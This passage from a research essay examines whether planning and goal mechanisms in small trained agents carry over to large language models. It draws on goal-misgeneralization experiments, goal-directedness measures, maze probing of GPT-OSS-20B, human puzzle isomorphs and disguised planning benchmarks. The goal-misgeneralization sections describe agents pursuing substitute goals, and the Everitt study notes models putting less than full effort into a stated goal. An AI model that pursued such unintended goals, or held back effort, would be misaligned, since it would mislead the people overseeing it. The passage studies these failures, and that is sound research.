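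*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma. Let U be the objective that training rewards and V a rival objective. The training environments leave the goal ambiguous if, in every one of them,

the policies that are optimal for U = the policies that are optimal for V,

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Suppose there is also a new environment in which every policy that is optimal for V does very badly on U. Then a training process that may produce any capable agent that optimises U in training may produce one that pursues V and fails in the new environment. The lemma establishes only that this can happen. How often it does depends on which of the possible agents training tends to produce.

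### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers had already seen this in trained agents. It is usually called goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. The best-known of these uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring it.

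In another of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a useful subgoal. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Even one agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another, used in training, that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the character stood by the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had been. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the character ran on through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. A researcher who inferred the goal from the reward estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

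The closest real counterpart to the two Sokoban networks comes from experiments with agents in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to find out why. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. When offered a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

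The explanation seems to be that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. Against plain black backgrounds, agents trained on the yellow line split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, though many had no strong preference. The choice of channel was only part of the explanation, since an agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Still, agents with the same design, reward and training procedure ended up heading for different things.

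More varied training often prevents these failures. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels by regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, also helps, since this can favour levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. Varied training works only if it includes such levels, and the developers of a large model may not know which substitutes to rule out.

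Other researchers have tried to predict what an agent will pursue from how it was trained. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and fitted a score to each object so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

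For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of cases. Training had never made these agents choose between objects, so it hadn't required this consistency. The agents also kept some of their preference for features rewarded in the first stage of training after the second stage had rewarded something else. Frontier models also go through several stages of training, which partly motivated the study, but results from small maze agents can't establish that early goals persist in frontier models.

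None of these experiments shows that the agents plan. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization doesn't require a mesa-optimizer. An agent can consistently head for the wrong thing without any known search or stored plan. A network can also store a plan without researchers knowing what it is for, so planning and goals have to be tested separately.

### Defining goal-directedness

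The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, often called the intentional stance, the question is how well the attribution works, and nobody has to find a goal inside the system. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a formal measure. For a single choice it is

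score = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions).

The prediction assumes that the system is pursuing the goal with some level of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The researchers pick whichever level fits best. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives 80 per cent, so the score is

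0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time still scores 0.19, because the measure detects any systematic relation to the cheese.

This measure cannot tell the two Sokoban networks apart on their training levels, where "boxes on targets" and "boxes on red squares" describe the same outcomes and so predict the same moves and get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the situations the system is in. They suggest that a true goal might predict behaviour across changes of situation, but a spurious one only across some. The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers think to measure. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*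 (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler test, which checks whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that rarely give rewards, but this also depends on the environment.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address a different problem, that a system may fail because it lacks ability. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the abilities it has towards a given goal:

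goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one test, language models built towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Each model's score was the fraction it achieved of the possible improvement over random choices. For example, if random choices give towers of 15 cm on average and full use of a model's measuring ability would give 18 cm, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores 2/3. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

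Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models far weaker than current ones, so the scores are out of date. The definition is still useful because it captures how much effort a system puts into a goal, which a route through a puzzle doesn't. Another test measured persistence by making a tower collapse and recording whether the model rebuilt it. Models that scored higher on the main tasks generally rebuilt more. A low score is still ambiguous, because developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short. The model could then be stopping early to balance brevity against building the tower. Everitt and colleagues measured pursuit only of the goal in the prompt, so they can't tell whether a low score reflects this trade-off or a lack of effort.

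### The limits of watching behaviour

Better behavioural tests would help, but what they can establish is limited. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and derive bounds on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do in new settings. Even under that favourable assumption, the same past behaviour can be consistent with several different future behaviours. A system that recognised a test might also behave well because doing so served some other goal.

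In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a problem that more data might not solve. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Its goal can be described still more narrowly or broadly, and its behaviour in one maze fits many of these descriptions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system and depends partly on the model an observer uses to describe it.

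Safety researchers don't need to go as far as that conclusion. Offering the mouse a different cheese, or food that isn't cheese, would rule out some descriptions, and for many purposes it is enough to know which ones remain. The two Sokoban networks differ observably once the colours change. But the argument is a good reason to state a claim about a goal as a prediction about particular changes, since we can predict very little from "the network wants to solve the puzzle" until someone specifies what counts as the same puzzle.

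Looking inside the system may not reveal its goal either. Different networks, or different parts of one network, may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms, so a probe that finds the goal in one may miss it in another. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its internal state wouldn't reveal that it was looking for cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence that goals have no readable internal form. Probes normally read activations on chosen inputs rather than raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers may have been at fault.

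### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model, using both behavioural and internal evidence. The model received each maze as text, with one symbol per square, and was told to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. It reasoned in writing, then chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open floors to mazes without loops. On average, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, with 100 per cent of moves optimal on open grids and 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes.

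Rotating, reflecting or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The tests could have missed a small difference, but the measured effects were slight. The model therefore doesn't seem to rely on a crude habit such as heading down and to the right.

Keys influenced the model more. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. We would expect about half if it were indifferent between the routes.

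Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening a door. Either way, something other than the stated goal affected the route. The agent that collected too many keys behaved similarly, but the effect here was much weaker, and the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of the runs without a door.

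To study the model's internal picture of the maze, the researchers trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. For each square, a probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. A nonlinear probe was right about 70 per cent of the time overall and 75.7 per cent on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time. The decoded maps usually marked the goal's true position but also marked squares around it, and they showed walls poorly. The gap between the probes may mean that the model stores the map in a complicated form, or that the nonlinear probe computes part of the map itself.

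Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map. On average, 57.9 per cent of moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal on the decoded one. They read this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map, and that the model was still heading for the goal on that map. Comparing moves with the decoded maze is a sensible way to separate goals from beliefs, which could not have been done from behaviour alone.

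The 57.9 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right by chance. It needs a comparison with such maps. Conversely, among moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 per cent were right in the real maze on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest. In many of those cases the model was presumably using information that the decoded map lacked. At every grid size, the real maze explained the model's moves at least slightly better than the decoded map did.

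Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent before. Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning, but even then the probe got five moves in a row right at most 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction, and a probe can exploit this without reading any plan.

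The causal tests were mostly negative. Arghal and colleagues paired small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then patched activations from one maze into the other. Patching a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, even at the symbols for the squares that differed. Patching the whole grid at every layer did change the move, but that is almost the same as giving the model the other maze, so it doesn't show where the model represents the goal. The information may be spread over many layers, or the model may recover it by attending to the prompt again. By the ranking in the previous section, the study has behavioural evidence and decoding but no specific causal intervention, whereas Bush and colleagues could reroute the Sokoban player by editing one layer.

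The study covers some parts of goal pursuit. The model can complete a necessary subgoal, its activations contain rough information about the goal's location, and an irrelevant object can divert it. But the user chose the goal, and the prompt explained the subgoal. The goal stayed fixed and visible in the text, so the model had little need to remember it through changing circumstances. The model also didn't have to weigh a competing aim, or work out what the goal was, as Simon's architect does.

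The study also doesn't show which description of the goal the model follows. Every maze marked the goal with the letter G, including the rotated and reflected ones. A model that follows the instructions and a model that heads for G because it is a familiar symbol for "goal" would have gone to the same square. Changing the instructions so that K marked the goal and G marked a useless key would distinguish the two models, just as repainting the target distinguishes the two Sokoban networks.

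## The same puzzle in different words

Swapping the letters K and G in a maze prompt changes the text a model reads but not the maze. Premise 3 is that a planning mechanism survives changes like this. From the 1970s onwards, psychologists tested the same premise on people by giving them one puzzle in several disguises.

### One puzzle, three stories

Two problems are isomorphs if we can pair each state of one with exactly one state of the other so that the starting states match, the goal states match, and

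a move from s to t is legal in one problem ⇔ a move from the partner of s to the partner of t is legal in the other.

Isomorphs have the same number of states, the same dead ends and the same shortest solution. A program that searched using only the states and moves would need equally many steps to solve each one.

Most of the research used the Tower of Hanoi, which VanLehn gives as a classic example of a knowledge-lean task. Its simplest form has three pegs and three disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time from the top of one stack to another peg, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any peg, and the size rule determines the order on each peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

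John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the puzzle as stories about three monsters and three globes, each in small, medium and large. In the "move" version, the monsters pass the globes to one another. In the "change" version, each monster keeps its globe but can alter the globe's size. Every monster should end up with a globe of its own size. The rules, which Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, set out for both versions, match those of the Tower of Hanoi one by one:

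| | Tower of Hanoi | "Move" version | "Change" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things that move | Disks | Globes | Monsters, each with one globe |
| Places they can be | Pegs | Monsters | Globe sizes |
| Matching order | Small, medium, large disk | Large, medium, small globe | Large, medium, small monster |
| Rule 1 | Move one disk at a time | Transfer one globe at a time | Change one globe at a time |
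| Rule 2 | Move only the smallest disk on a peg | If a monster holds two globes, transfer only the larger | If two globes are the same size, change only the larger monster's |
| Rule 3 | Never put a disk on a peg that holds a smaller one | Never give a globe to a monster holding a larger one | Never change a globe to the size of a larger monster's globe |

The monster stories reverse the order of sizes, so the large globe plays the part of the small disk. To move the medium disk to a peg that holds the small disk, the solver first has to move the small disk elsewhere. Both monster versions have the same step. In the move version, the medium monster is holding the large globe and has to give it away before it can receive the medium one. In the change version, the large monster's globe is medium-sized and has to change to another size before the medium monster's globe can become medium-sized.

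### A sixteenfold difference

In their 1977 chapter *Psychological Differences Among Problem Isomorphs*, Hayes and Simon reported that people took about twice as long on the change version as on the move version. Some other alterations to the story hardly mattered, such as whether the monsters acted on their globes or on themselves. In *Why Are Some Problems Hard?* (1985), Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared a wider range of versions. Average solution times ran from 1.83 minutes for the original disks and pegs to 29.39 minutes for the hardest version, about 16 times as long.

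The number of states and the length of the shortest solution can't explain this, because they are the same in every version. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon found an explanation by examining the mental steps within a single move. In the move version, checking rule 2 means comparing two globes that the same monster holds. Checking rule 3 means comparing globes that different monsters hold, so the solver has to keep one of them in mind. In the change version, the solver also has to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it with anything. When the researchers briefly flashed single moves and asked whether they were legal, people answered more slowly the more things they had to imagine.

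The extra time per move was still far too small to explain a sixteenfold difference. Most of the difference came from a long early phase in which people moved slowly and ended up as far from the goal as they had started. Then, in the last minute or so, they went almost straight to the solution. The early phase was much longer in the harder versions, but the final phase was nearly identical in all of them.

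In the final phase, people planned moves in pairs, such as clearing a globe out of the way and then putting another in its place. On the last five moves, they typically paused, made two moves, paused again and made three. Earlier in the session, when a situation called for the same kind of pair, they made the two moves as a pair no more often than chance.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model to explain why planning came so late. Its working memory holds about five items, which must include the rules, any subgoals and whatever the solver is imagining. Before practice, the rule about where a globe may go takes up four items in the move version and five in the change version. At a load of five, each item has an even chance of being lost. When the simulated solver breaks a rule, it may learn to store that rule as one item, which frees memory for planning. Kotovsky and Kushmerick chose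 the limit of five to suit these data, so the timing experiments are better evidence for the memory explanation than the model's fit. They also mention John Anderson's rival account, in which planning ahead is possible from the start but initially takes more effort than it saves.

On either account, people given one wording soon began to plan, while people given another went most of half an hour without planning. So people can use different processes to solve puzzles with the same formal structure, even though they all have human brains. Once they had mastered the rules, their processes became much the same, so someone who watched only the last minute of each session would have concluded that the wording made no difference.

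After its long training, the Sokoban network is more like a person in that last minute. From its planning mechanism, we can learn how a system behaves when it gets a task in a form it has thoroughly learned, but much less about how a system behaves when it meets a new task in an unfamiliar form, as an AI agent often does.

### Rules held in the display

The difficulty depends partly on which rules solvers have to remember. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, call a rule internal if the solver has to remember it, and external if the physical set-up enforces it or makes it obvious. With real pegs, solvers don't have to remember rule 2, because a disk can't move while others are on top of it. In another of their versions, a waitress moves cups of coffee, and one rule doesn't need to be stated because breaking it would spill coffee in front of a customer.

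The experiment in *Thinking With a Mouse* kept the story but changed the display. People who could move the monsters' globes on a screen solved the change version in half the time of people using pencil and paper. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) gave people the Tower of Hanoi, the move version of the monster problem and a story about stripping paint, with standardised instructions and interfaces. The Tower of Hanoi was the easiest and the move version the hardest. Their explanation is that people could see most of the Tower's rules in the display but had to learn all the monsters' rules.

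Zhang and Norman warn that researchers who overlook the display will credit the solver with complex internal machinery that mostly reflects external structure. This applies to the Sokoban network, whose kernels always reach the correct neighbouring square because the picture and the internal state share the board's layout. A model that reads the board as lines of text has to work out which symbols are directly above and below each other. The path-extending mechanism could work in such a model only if something else first rebuilt the layout.

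### Carrying a solution across

If two versions of a puzzle require the same process, practice with one should help with the other. In 1974 Reed, Ernst and Banerji tested this with two river-crossing puzzles. In one, cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. In the other, no wife may be with other men unless her husband is there. The puzzles have similar but not identical structures, because it matters which husband belongs to which wife, whereas the missionaries are interchangeable. Solving one puzzle didn't reliably help people with the other until the experimenters explained how the two corresponded. Even then, only people who solved the couples puzzle first benefited.

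Gick and Holyoak's 1980 article *Analogical Problem Solving* used a looser analogy. In its puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. About 10 per cent of people solved the puzzle without the story, about 30 per cent after reading it, and about 75 per cent when also told that it might help. Many people therefore had the story in memory but didn't apply it without the hint.

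Gunzelmann and Blessing found the reverse. Each person solved 12 problems in each of three versions of the puzzle and got faster from one version to the next, although only two of the 37 could accurately describe what the versions had in common. Gunzelmann and Blessing think people had learned general strategies they could apply without noticing the similarity. Their participants had much more practice than those in earlier studies, and the interface stayed the same throughout, which probably made it easier to carry the strategies over.

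These results make failures on disguised puzzles hard to interpret. Someone who fails may lack the right process, or may have it but fail to apply it, like many readers of the fortress story. The same ambiguity arises when a language model solves a planning problem in one wording and fails in another.

### Planning problems with the names disguised

The best-known isomorph test for language models comes from PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022. One part, Blocksworld, has a robot hand pick up blocks and stack them into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same states and moves but renames them, so that picking up a block becomes "attacking" an object and stacking one block on another becomes "overcoming" it. The names make no difference to a conventional planning program, so it performs the same on both.

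Early language models did much worse on the disguised problems than on the plain ones. Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best ordinary language model they tested solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems, while none solved even 5 per cent of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones.

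More recent models can score close to the maximum on this test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged 97 per cent over four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Its scores varied so little between sets that its Mystery Blocksworld score must have been close to that average. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent, with large differences between sets.

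Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Sokoban, and made a copy of each with all the names replaced by random strings. The models had no outside tools, and a program checked every plan.

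| Model | Solved with plain names (of 360) | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The strongest conventional planner solved 234 problems with either set of names, so Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched it even without meaningful words. The names still affected every language model's results in the table, and the size of the effect didn't depend only on overall ability. Proportionally, GPT-5's score fell more than twice as much as that of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro.

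Recognising the puzzles behind the random names doesn't account for Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score. Its written reasoning suggests that it often recognised a puzzle and translated it back into familiar terms. It regularly identified Sokoban, Blocksworld and two other domains from their structure alone, which hardly any of Gunzelmann and Blessing's participants managed with their puzzles. But random names reduced its total by seven problems both in these four domains (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

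A model's process can change even when its scores stay similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. This resembles people's slower progress on the monster stories, but we can't tell from the token totals whether the model did extra work to read the problem or solved it in a different way.

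Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed an increasing share of the terms that describe a Blocksworld problem. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with no renaming to 40 per cent with every term renamed. The model never refused to try, and the additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. People in the early phase of the monster problems also made many illegal moves, because they hadn't yet mastered the rules. Renaming may therefore mainly disrupt the model's grasp of which actions are legal and leave any search mechanism intact. To find out, researchers would have to look for that mechanism inside the model.

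### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a study by Apple researchers started an argument about what puzzles can reveal about language models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The researchers chose these puzzles because they could enlarge each one without changing its rules. They usually gave a model 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

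On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones both kinds scored almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight disks, which takes 255. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were far from their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks.

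The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. It argued that the models could solve the puzzles but the tests had kept them from showing it.

The number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, so a full list soon becomes very long. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. A full list would not exceed that limit until about 13 disks. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts this arithmetic and argues instead that models choose to stop early.

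Output length doesn't explain the original collapse. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made mistakes long before they reached their output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, whereas a model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. They did drop towers of more than 12 disks from their revised paper. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models never cut their answers short on towers of up to eight disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks.

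An accumulation of small errors might explain it better. If a model gets each move right with probability q, independently of the others, then for n disks

probability of a perfect solution = q^(2ⁿ − 1).

A constant q doesn't explain the collapse, however. A model that solved 95 per cent of five-disk puzzles would have q ≈ 0.998 and would still solve about 66 per cent of eight-disk puzzles, well above zero. Mistakes must become more frequent as the puzzle or the text gets longer. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes how small random errors build up, and tests the idea on a ten-disk tower whose disks have randomly assigned labels, so a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy collapsed there too, following the predicted curve. This makes accumulated error a plausible cause, although other causes could produce a similar curve.

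**Impossible puzzles.** The river-crossing puzzle in the Apple study has actors who may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. This is the puzzle of the husbands and wives with new characters. With N pairs and a boat for k people, it has a solution only if

k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1.

Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen correctly pointed this out, and the revised paper leaves those cases out. Shojaee and colleagues note that their models mostly failed at three pairs anyway, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

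When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, it solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair version is easy because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so the solver only repeats a short pattern. The number of moves is a poor guide to how much planning a puzzle needs.

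**Asking for a program.** Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen acknowledges that the trials were too few for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues respond that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. The Decoder reports that Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR took the opposite view, that a model which explains the puzzle and writes a working program understands it in a functional sense. Chan also asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools it normally has. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) excluded from *BeyondBench* any problems whose solutions would exceed a model's output limit, and still found that GPT-5's accuracy fell by 16.81 per cent without tools.

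The program and the list of moves matter to premise 3 because they are two ways of answering the same puzzle. A model may well write the program by recalling a familiar one and produce the list by tracking disks from move to move. If so, success at one and failure at the other would show that the model used different processes for the same puzzle. Both sides mostly argued about whether the models could reason, and testing either kind of answer doesn't show how a model arrives at it.

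Lawsen later said that the comment was meant as "obvious satire" and had turned out to be indistinguishable from work that people submit seriously (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Shin (2025), who had discussed the comment in a journal club as genuine research, published a correction but maintained that the comment raised legitimate concerns. Even as satire, the comment is correct about the arithmetic of river crossings, but other evidence contradicts its claim about output length.

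Models newer than those in this dispute can produce plans far longer than a hundred moves. Corrêa and colleagues report many valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 for moving passengers by lift. These results show that the 2025 collapse wasn't a general limit on how long a plan a language model can produce. They come from different puzzles, though, so they don't establish how far the newest models would get with the Tower of Hanoi.

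### Testing a mechanism instead of a score

All these experiments with language models compare scores, but a model can get the same score on two versions of a puzzle by different processes. It can also get different scores by a single process that makes more errors with unfamiliar words. To test premise 3 itself, researchers would have to find a mechanism the model uses on one version and check whether it uses the same mechanism on the other.

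For a language model, the test could use Blocksworld. Researchers would first look for activations that represent a later move in the plain version and confirm that changing them changes the plan. They would then record those activations on a plain problem whose solution includes stacking block A on block C, and insert them while the model works on a disguised problem where it would normally stack A on B. If the two versions share the mechanism, the model should now "overcome" C with A, which is the disguised wording for stacking A on C, and should choose earlier moves that make this possible. If it writes "stack" instead, the inserted activations probably carried the word rather than the plan.

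The result could be a single number:

carry-over = (effect across versions − effect of random patches) / (effect within one version − effect of random patches).

Suppose a patch changes the plan as predicted in 80 per cent of cases within the plain version and in 45 per cent when moved from the plain version to the disguised one. Random patches do so in 10 per cent. The carry-over is (45 − 10)/(80 − 10), or one half. A value near 1 would support premise 3 for that pair of versions. A value near 0 would count against it, unless the model stores the same information in different places for the two versions. Researchers could check this by fitting a translation between the two on some problems and testing it on others. They should also use problems with the same words but different rules, where the transplanted plan ought not to work.

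The timing of a patch would matter too, because one that failed while a model was still working out the rules might succeed later. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised a disguised domain partway through its reasoning, and people's approaches to the Tower of Hanoi converged only near the end. Researchers would therefore need to intervene at several points before concluding that a mechanism was absent.

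The Sokoban network needs a different test, because it can't process text and may not recognise the objects on a repainted board. Researchers could freeze the kernels that extend and prune paths, retrain only the first stage on repainted boards, and check whether the old path channels again predict and control the moves. If the network soon recovered its skill, its planner would not depend on the colours it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues have already replaced the network's last stage to make it play on larger boards. This showed that the planner can work with a new output stage, but the boards were still drawn in the original style.

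None of the studies of disguised planning problems ran this kind of test. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their mazes but compared only the model's performance. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tested whether the computations of individual attention heads carry over between prompts, and found that they might not.

The tree network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied comes closest to passing. The labels on its trees are arbitrary, so two trees of the same shape with different labels are isomorphs, and the network climbs from the goal to the root in the same way on both. But the network receives every tree as a list of links in one fixed format, with labels it saw throughout training. The monster stories changed much more than labels, because they turned the places where disks can sit into the sizes of globes.

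## When two networks share a mechanism

The tree network uses the same procedure on trees with different labels, but this is evidence about only one network. Premise 4 is that a large model contains the small network's mechanism, or something that does the same job. One way to judge how likely this is for the Sokoban mechanism is to check whether other findings from small networks also held in large models. That requires a standard for calling two mechanisms the same.

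### Five kinds of match

Researchers often report a circuit as a list of parts, such as heads 1 and 2 in layer 4. The list itself can't carry over to another model, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If someone retrained the same model from different random starting weights, another head might do the job. Trott therefore proposes five axes on which circuits in different models can correspond:

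| Axis | Example of a match between two models |
|---|---|
| Function | Removing a certain head from either model stops it continuing repeated patterns |
| Position | The heads that do this are about halfway through the layers in both models |
| Development | The heads appear in both models after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation to other parts | In both models, the heads depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
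| Configuration | Both models arrange the same numbers in a circle in their activations |

Trott regards a match in function as the minimum standard, and probably the only necessary one. Matches on the other axes make it more plausible that two circuits are alike. Trott's blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* compares this with neuroscience. No two brains are identical, so neuroscientists match cells across brains by the genes they express, their connections and their firing patterns.

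Three of the axes (a mechanism's position, neighbours and time of appearance) are little help in comparing the Sokoban network with a language model, because the two have different parts and different training. Premise 4 would therefore have to rest mainly on function, perhaps with some support from configuration.

### The same heads at different sizes

Trott tried out the axes on an easy case, attention heads that attend to the previous token. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models released with snapshots from throughout their training. Trott used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each with different random seeds. At 16 points in training, each model read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score was

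score = (1 / (n − 1)) × sum of the attention each token gives to the one before it,

leaving out the first token, which has nothing before it. If the second, third and fourth tokens of a four-token sentence give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their attention to the token before, the head scores 0.8.

Strong previous-token heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve based only on training step explained 95 per cent of the variation in the models' highest scores. Over training, the scores of two versions of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads scored higher.

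The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, they showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers.

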